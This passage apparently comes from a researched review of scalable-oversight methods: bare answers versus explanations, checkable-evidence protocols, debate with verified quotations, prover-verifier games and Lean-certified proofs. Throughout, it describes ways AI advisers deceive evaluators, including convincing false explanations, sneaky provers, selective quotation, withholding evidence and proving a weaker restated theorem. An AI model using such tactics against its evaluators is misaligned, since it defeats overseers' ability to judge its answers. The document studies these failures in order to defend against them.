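| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 65.4% |

The three-point gain came from people following correct advice more often (p = 0.007). The small rise in following wrong advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). For these participants, withholding the explanation would have lowered accuracy and given little or no protection against wrong advice. Someone who accepted every piece of advice, including the wrong advice, would have scored 75%, higher than either group.

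Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two extra verdicts, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. The extra verdicts made people follow right advice 4.9 points more often and wrong advice 6.1 points more often. The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to correctness. Two extra one-word verdicts can therefore persuade people without any argument, so a developer who withholds explanations would also need to watch for added verdicts like these.

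Both papers cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations add no detectable benefit over predictions alone. That result is an average over AIs that mostly gave honest advice, but a restriction on persuasion has to work against an AI that gives dishonest advice.

### Explanations for false answers

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations for deliberately false answers. In the study, 1,192 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the labels were wrong.

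| | Effect of a false label alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Explanations made the deception worse, but leaving them out would have prevented less than a third of the harm, because the label alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect on both kinds of headline. Participants had no source to check, so they could compare the label only with what they already believed.

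People who said they trusted AI more also moved further towards a false label shown without an explanation, by about 0.38 points on false headlines for each standard deviation of trust. Adding an explanation didn't detectably change the influence of trust. People answered the trust questionnaire after the task, so their answers may partly reflect how much they had just relied on the AI. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking didn't detectably protect people, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more vulnerable to a deceptive explanation.

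The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Deceptive explanations shifted ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more than honest ones, but Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. If people began by leaning towards the right answer, they also had more room on the scale to move away from it than towards it. The comparison between labels with and without explanations avoids this problem.

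### More confidence, but no better judgment

Explanations can also make people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model had answered a question correctly. The questions came from academic tests and trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. On the academic questions, people who read the models' usual explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

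Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. People scored 59–60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 75–78%.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and were nearly bare answers, with only a phrase such as "I am sure" added. People's confidence rose with each increase in length. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest version, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

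People were much less confident in the model's answer when it wrote "I am not sure", however long the response was. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to how sure the model was. When they kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve.

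A bare answer with a reliable confidence level might therefore be more useful than one with an argument. The confidence level would have to come from the model's internal probabilities or its record on similar questions, because a model trained on approval would soon learn to write "I am sure". Training may also make the internal probabilities less reliable.

Explanations may fail to improve judgment partly because people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. In one round, the explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. All the participants shown it had passed an ordinary attention check, but 87% missed it. The test was harsh because the AI was agreeing with the choice each of them had already made. But in 45% of all cases, people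 spent under five seconds considering the AI's advice. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after seeing it, and those who took longest did no better than the others.

### What the evaluator knows independently

An evaluator who knows nothing about the question and sees only an answer has to guess, as people did in Ought's experiment with film reviews, or defer to the model. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues saw explanations but had little expertise, and they mostly deferred, choosing the model's answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time in those cases.

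An evaluator's knowledge helps catch errors only if it covers questions that the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator knows the answers to 20 of the 100 and accepts the AI's answers to the rest. If those 20 are a typical sample, the AI gets five of them wrong, and the evaluator's corrections raise the number of correct answers to 80. If the AI answers all 20 correctly, the evaluator catches nothing and the number stays at 75. The overlap between what the evaluator knows and what the AI gets right can be large, as it was in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

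In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suspect that this strategy contributed to an encouraging early result. Bowman and colleagues had reported in 2022 that people who could question a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that right answers followed shorter exchanges (an average of 4.5 turns, against 5.6 for wrong answers). People did best when they asked the model nothing, which suggests that they already knew the answer. Such prior knowledge gives people less of an advantage as models learn more. On a reading test where participants had no time to finish the story, conversation length made no clear difference.

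Giving evaluators time to look for evidence may not be enough either. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's list of useful things to look up.

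Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. When they found nothing that contradicted the answer, many took that as confirmation. The list gave them little help. Experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

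Everyone in this experiment read GPT-4's reasoning, so the results can't show whether a bare answer would have biased people less. But someone who sees only the answer can still look for evidence to support it. Recchia and colleagues add that even an evaluator who guesses what the model would say may be biased in the same way.

A stricter rule would also withhold the answer until the evaluator has done some work on the question. Spillner and colleagues cite experiments in which making people decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance or improved results, although people liked deciding first less. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer but did all their research afterwards.

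### Explanations that exposed errors

Some people do catch errors by using what a model says beyond its answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the same paper, describes an experiment in which 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. On average, the discussion increased the odds this half gave to the model's preferred answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other half. Those who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model's preferred answer was wrong (p < 0.001).

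This finding was exploratory. The planned test found no significant advantage in overall accuracy, which was 73% with both arguments and 69% without them. People who had read both arguments also gave slightly less accurate probability estimates. Still, participants reached the right answer 72 times when the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they got the model to contradict itself or combined information from several of its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. A rule limiting the model to a bare answer would have prevented both kinds of exchange.

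Weak reasoning can also reveal an error. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when their facts didn't logically support their conclusions, with belief 0.35 points lower than after logically valid explanations. This benefit may disappear after training on human approval, since RLHF removed many such clues in the study by Wen and colleagues. Such training makes it more necessary to restrict explanations, and it also removes some of the clues that the restriction would have hidden.

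Explanations seem most useful when people can check them independently, and a developer can require explanations designed to be checked. A developer can also show evidence without an argument. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims using either a model's explanation or a search engine. People who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people both was no better than giving them the search results alone.

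The models in that study are old, but the result suggests a compromise between showing only the answer and showing the answer with an argument. In the lease example, the evaluator would see "No" and the text of clause 9. This is safest if something other than the policy chooses the text, since a misleading policy could show clause 9 and leave out another clause that changes clause 9's effect.

### Bare answers as a baseline in debate research

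Studies of AI debate test whether an evaluator judges better after hearing two sides. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be right or wrong. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for an answer it chooses.

Recchia and colleagues report that human judges have done better with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They know of no published test in which people judged better under any such method than under open consultancy with a leading model. These comparisons lack a group that saw only the answer, so they can't show whether the adviser's argument helped or harmed people's judgment.

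*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) included bare answers, but all the judges were models. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker one decided whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with a defence from the model that wrote it, the solution with one statement from a separate critic, or a full debate. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

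The table shows macro-F1 scores on 976 programming problems. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that always gives the same verdict scores below 0.5. Qwen3.5-122B wrote the solutions for the first three columns, and gpt-oss-120B wrote those for the last.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | Qwen3.5-122B | gpt-oss-20B |
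|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| Solution and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.777 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.769 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.787 |

Withholding the author's defence changed scores little, by at most about 0.03 in either direction. On the visual puzzles, defences helped judges recognize correct solutions but also led them to approve more wrong ones, much as explanations did for people. These authors were defending solutions they had chosen, and nobody had trained them to persuade the judge, so allowing a defence could do more harm with a policy optimized for approval.

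A bare solution was enough for judges that could check it. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the larger one raised the score on bare solutions from 0.661 to 0.801. That gain was about three quarters of what the smaller judge gained from a critique. The judges could read the whole problem, which many human evaluators of AI answers don't have time to do.

The critique helped in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested. With the smaller Qwen judge, it cut approval of wrong solutions by 35 points and raised approval of right ones by about two. With a pair of Claude Opus models, it mainly corrected the judge's excessive doubt, raising approval of right solutions by 33 points, but it also raised approval of wrong ones by 8.5 points.

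In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the critique did not detectably help. Critiques also seemed to make the judges less likely to check the work themselves. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge had worked through the solution in 67% of cases when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw a critique.

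## Accepting a claim only after it passes small checks

A developer can keep evaluators checking the work themselves by making checks a condition of acceptance. The model can write at any length, but the evaluator accepts its claim only after carrying out enough small checks, and only the results of those checks count, so eloquence has no direct effect on the verdict.

The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this setup to a language model and a person who has limited time and makes mistakes.

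### The protocol

1. The evaluator fixes the claim and the records it refers to. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins.
2. The model makes its case, and the evaluator asks for a specific detail.
3. The model supplies the detail and the evaluator checks it. One failed check ends the review with a rejection.
4. Each passed check increases a running evidence value, which starts at 1.
5. The evaluator accepts once the value reaches a threshold set in advance. If that hasn't happened after T rounds, the evaluator rejects the claim, which may still be true.

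The evaluator may also ask for clarification, but the reply earns no evidence and still uses up a round.

How much a pass is worth depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the evaluator carries it out correctly, whatever the model answers. Let c be the lowest probability that the evaluator does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check results in a pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most

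q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Passing a check multiplies the evidence value by 1/q̄. If a check catches half of all false claims and the evaluator is 90% reliable, q̄ is 0.55 and each pass multiplies the value by about 1.8. A check that every false claim would pass has q = 1, so passing it leaves the value unchanged.

To keep false acceptance at or below a level δ, the evaluator sets the threshold at 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. The first theorem is that for a false claim, and for every strategy the model could use,

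P(evaluator ever accepts) ≤ δ.

The proof treats the evidence value as a bet. When the claim is false, the value grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never exceeds its starting value of 1. Because the value is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that came before. Unlike an experiment, the theorem gives an upper bound on exploitability, though the bound is only as reliable as the values of q and c it uses.

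The second theorem covers true claims. Suppose an honest model gives an adequate answer in round m with probability at least a_m, the evaluator checks it correctly with probability at least c_m, and K rounds without error are enough to reach the threshold within the budget. Then

P(evaluator accepts) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

In the example with q̄ = 0.55, the evidence value exceeds 20 after six checks. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim has at least a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of being accepted.

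### How many checks a conference schedule needs

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a model that proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements, with one availability check per session and two checks for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, one for shared rooms and one for shared speakers. In each round the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule fails when the organiser draws the speaker check for that pair, however well the model argues.

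A schedule with a conflict violates at least one of its J requirements, so each draw exposes it with probability at least 1/J, and q = 1 − 1/J. If the organiser makes no mistakes, false acceptance falls below 5% after

n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − 1/J))

checks, or about three times J.

| Requirements (J) | Checks needed, no human error | Checks needed, 90% reliability | Guaranteed acceptance of a good schedule, 90% reliability |
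|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 32 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 59 | 66 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 299 | 332 | practically zero |

An organiser with time for only twenty random checks would miss a single conflict among 100 requirements 82% of the time. Checking all 100 once would be quicker than checking 299 drawn at random, and if the organiser made no mistakes, it would show for certain whether there was a conflict.

Random checks save work only when a false claim must fail many of the possible checks. If every faulty schedule broke at least ten of its 100 requirements, 29 random draws would catch a faulty schedule at least 95% of the time. Some mathematical claims have this property. To check a claim that the matrix C is the product of A and B, an evaluator can pick a random list t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong anywhere, the two differ at least half the time, so five independent checks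 miss the error at most one time in 32.

An organiser will also want to follow up on suspicious entries, which gives the model some influence over what gets checked. Zhang and colleagues allow this if each round has a fixed chance of being a random draw. The model sees the question but not how the organiser chose it, so it can't limit its honest answers to the random draws. Only the random draws count as evidence, so if they make up one round in five, the number of checks rises from 332 to 1,663.

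### Human error and fatigue

Adding checks catches more false claims but also increases the chance of rejecting a true one by mistake. With 299 checks, mistakes would have to occur in fewer than about one in 1,300 checks for the organiser to accept a conflict-free schedule at least 80% of the time.

When individual checks are strong, a range of review lengths can work. In one of the paper's calculations, each check catches 80% of false claims, and the evaluator's reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points per round. Reviews of two to eleven rounds then accept less than 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. The range shrinks if the evaluator has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the rounds, because more rounds leave less effort for each. With the smallest effort budget that Zhang and colleagues tried, only reviews of two to four rounds worked.

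Small checks can still be better than one large one. Multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices in full would expose any error, but if a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, the guaranteed limit on false acceptance is no lower than 6.2%. Five random-vector checks with the same total effort lower that limit to 3.3% and accept at least 91% of true claims. This advantage depends on assumptions about how tiring each task is. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that the full multiplication was half as demanding, it also met their targets of at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% acceptance of true claims.

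These reliability figures are illustrative, since no people took part in the study. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the verifier. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to stay convincing, but the difference could be chance. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. Haiku followed neither prescribed checks nor an evidence threshold, so these results don't test the theorems. They suggest that a verifier who just asks questions until satisfied may offer little protection on hard material.

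Presentation can also regain some influence through c, the theorem's reliability figure. This figure must hold for every answer the model might give, including an accurate one whose layout makes the comparison hard. A fixed template for the records would leave the model less room to use such a layout.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

The protocol does not change the model. Earlier work tried to train models to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution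 became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right.

The remedy was a game with three roles. A small model, the verifier, scores solutions. A larger model plays both a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover, which should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round has two stages:

- The researchers train a fresh verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
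- They then train the prover by reinforcement learning, using different problems. The helpful role earns reward for being correct and convincing, and the sneaky role for being incorrect and convincing.

The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses, and the next verifier learns from its tricks. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the game, a stable outcome in which the verifier commits first exists exactly when the helpful prover can always give correct solutions that the verifier accepts while the verifier rejects every wrong one. Real training has no such guarantee and no equivalent of a known q.

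Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed longer to find convincing wrong solutions. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more correctly. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, although it had become much better at maths. About 70 people made nearly 16,000 judgments, without being told whether they were right.

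The same training also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. In a pilot with ten people, participants' accuracy in judging the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round as its errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues warn that participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, the setup closest to ordinary RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy in the same pilot did not change significantly.

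Verifiers can learn to judge style here too, instead of checking the maths. In early rounds, a tiny model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by their surface features, so a verifier could score well by recognizing which role had written a solution. With the most successful reward, the two styles became nearly indistinguishable in later rounds. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to degenerate text, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow.

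### The legibility tax and a translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their design partly caused the tax, because the same text had to be both the model's working and its explanation to others. They suggested letting one model reason without restrictions on form and training a second to rewrite the result. They also worried that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions.

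Kim and Lee train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is given the right answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. A small verifier tries to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for being highly convincing.

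| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 maths problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But the 22.3% probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old (Llama 2 and Qwen2).

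More importantly, nobody tested whether people could check the translations. Kim and Lee report that the translations looked shorter and more structured, which is little evidence of whether an evaluator would spot an error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a simpler test, in which a weaker model tries to continue a partly finished piece of reasoning. That could help to screen translators, but a human trial like the one in 2024 would still be needed to show that their translations make wrong answers easier to reject.

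### Verified quotations

When questions are about a document, software can check that every quotation in an answer is genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched word for word. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a system, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

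Khan and colleagues also tried removing either the quotations or the arguments. Model judges did worst when they saw only arguments and best when they saw only quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer more. This is one of the clearer results in favour of restricting content, since the restriction removed misleading material and kept what the judge needed. It held both in debate and in consultancy, where there is only one adviser. However, Khan and colleagues tested it only on model judges, and kept the arguments in their human experiments because people find them more natural to read. The model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

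An adviser can mislead an evaluator even when its quotations are genuine. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), skilled human debaters acted as advisers, with verified quotations highlighted in yellow. Those defending the wrong answer still persuaded the evaluator 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, but today's models are more persuasive than expert debaters in other settings, so the human figure may be the better guide to how often they would succeed.

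### When a few fact checks make judging worse

A judge could also put yes-or-no questions to a reliable source. In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented worlds, each described in about a page of text that the judge never saw. The judge could ask another model whether the page supported a statement, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either another copy of Llama 3.3 70B or a model with eight billion parameters. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, over 318 debates for each entry.

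| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few questions than with none, even though the smaller judge, unlike the larger one, had clear room to improve. With twenty questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the harm seems to come from checking with only a few questions.

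Many of the new errors occurred when the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. This pattern accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. In the lease example, an evaluator might ask whether clause 9 lets the tenant leave on written notice, hear that it does, and accept the wrong answer with more confidence than before. A false claim would always pass that check, so under the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, passing it would not count as evidence for the claim.

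The larger judge's new errors came more often from the source of the facts. In one case, the judge asked whether a payment had been made "without dispute". The page recorded the payment and didn't mention any dispute, but the reply was "no" instead of "not addressed". This discredited an honest debater over a detail. With so few questions, one wrong reply can greatly affect the judge's decision.

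### Selective quotation

Suppose clause 9 of the lease reads, "The tenant may end this tenancy by giving sixty days' written notice." Quoting only "The tenant may end this tenancy" would still produce an exact match, so the software would mark the quotation as verified. A string match shows that the words are in the document, but not whether the next words change their meaning or whether clause 31 overrides them.

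Michael and colleagues found that advisers misled people mainly by withholding evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the evaluator had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Quoting more of the story didn't solve this. Advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters 3.5%, yet evaluators were right 74% of the time with an adviser and 84% with a debate. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote what the other side left out.

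Optimizing arguments for persuasiveness makes the difference larger. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, model judges became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate with two debaters, although both formats used verified quotations. But an opponent helps only if it finds the right passage. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence.

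Automated checks may miss misleading or unsupported claims. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave model judges a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression, and reports that judges underuse verdicts of this kind. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automated citation checks agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because they could not evaluate whether a real work supported the claim it was cited for.

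An evaluator without an opponent or a dependable judge could read clauses of the lease picked at random rather than by the model. But if only one of the lease's sixty clauses defeats the tenant's claim, bringing the chance of missing it below 5% would take 179 random draws with replacement, so reading all sixty would be faster.

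## Proofs, code and tests in place of prose

Quotation-matching software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the answer. For some tasks, software can check the whole answer. The model submits something like a formal proof or a program with tests, and the evaluator learns only whether it passed. That result is a single bit, as short as the bare "yes" in the lease example, but the model can't pass just by asserting that its answer is correct. The proof or program can be millions of lines long, because nobody has to read all of it.

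### How a proof assistant accepts a proof

A proof assistant is software for checking proofs written in a formal language. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used one called Lean for major results. The user begins with a formal statement, which expresses the theorem in Lean's language and determines what counts as a proof of it. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The completed proof is called a proof term.

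People and models usually write short commands called tactics, which search for a proof term, instead of writing the term directly. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the term. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it shouldn't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on how the term was found.

Of these two tiny theorems, only the first is true:

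```
theorem first : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl

-- Every leading mathematician agrees that this is obvious.
theorem second : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

The proof `rfl`, short for reflexivity, works only if both sides of the equation come out the same when the kernel computes them. Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. These turn 2 + 2 into ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1, which is 4, so the kernel accepts the first theorem and rejects the second. The line about leading mathematicians is a comment, and Lean discards comments, however long or persuasive, before it builds the proof term.

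A theorem's name can still mislead readers. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Proving that statement doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis unless the two mean the same thing.

### Two AI proofs from 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that apparently nobody had yet understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also found many of its citations irrelevant and confusing.

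Prose this bad would put off almost any human evaluator, but it didn't affect whether the kernel accepted the proof. A checker that ignores presentation protects true results from bad writing, as well as evaluators from persuasive writing. But the certificate doesn't explain why the theorem holds. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra for sensible claims about one component of the proof, and it pieced them together from all over the paper. Mathematicians who want to understand the theorem may therefore end up reading a model's free-form explanations, although a mistake in those explanations can't make the theorem false.

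A formal proof can also differ from the written argument that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the arguments in the Lean code and the written paper differ. To control m derivatives of one function, a lemma in the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean versions require m + 5. A later estimate differs in both form and derivation. These differences don't threaten the theorem, because Lean has certified the proof in the code, but that certificate doesn't cover the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written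 argument is wrong.

They also give a school-level example of how such a mismatch arises. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT-6 a bad proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The chatbot returned valid Lean code based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An evaluator who took the valid code as confirmation of the user's proof would have accepted a wrong argument for a true theorem.

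### What people still have to judge

If a false claim comes with a certificate, one of two things has gone wrong. Either the formal statement differs from the claim and nobody noticed, or the checker accepted an invalid proof. If no policy can bring about the first with probability above s, or the second with probability above k, then

E ≤ s + k,

where E is exploitability, as before.

One way to reduce s is to keep the model away from the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them:

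1. A trusted person writes a challenge file, which contains the statement without a proof.
2. The model submits a solution, and comparator builds it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the user's system from harmful code.
3. Comparator confirms that the solution's statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition the statement uses.
4. It checks the proof with several independently written kernels and rejects any axiom that the user has not permitted.

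The last step matters because an axiom is an assumption Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add a false one. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms a given proof depends on.

The challenge file is easy to check if trusted definitions already exist. Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, has expert-checked definitions but lacks many advanced ones. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, stating one formal version of the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. The post's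 author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. The best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since a badly defined group would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem false, but it is a different kind of assurance from a person reading the definitions.

Running the check can also require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked the same author to examine 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

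Readers also need to know which theorem the certificate covers. Xena counts about 38 cases, among 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper alongside Lean code could easily assume it does, and so be persuaded by the words "checked in Lean" to accept a theorem that Lean hasn't checked.

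### How often formal statements miss their meaning

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that mistakenly allows zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. The mistake mostly wastes effort, since a false statement has no valid proof.

A statement that is too easy does more damage. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum, meaning a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Reversing the order of x and y gives "for every y, there is an x where the function is at least as high", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. A model that wrote the reversed version could prove it immediately and receive a certificate for a theorem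 it hadn't proved.

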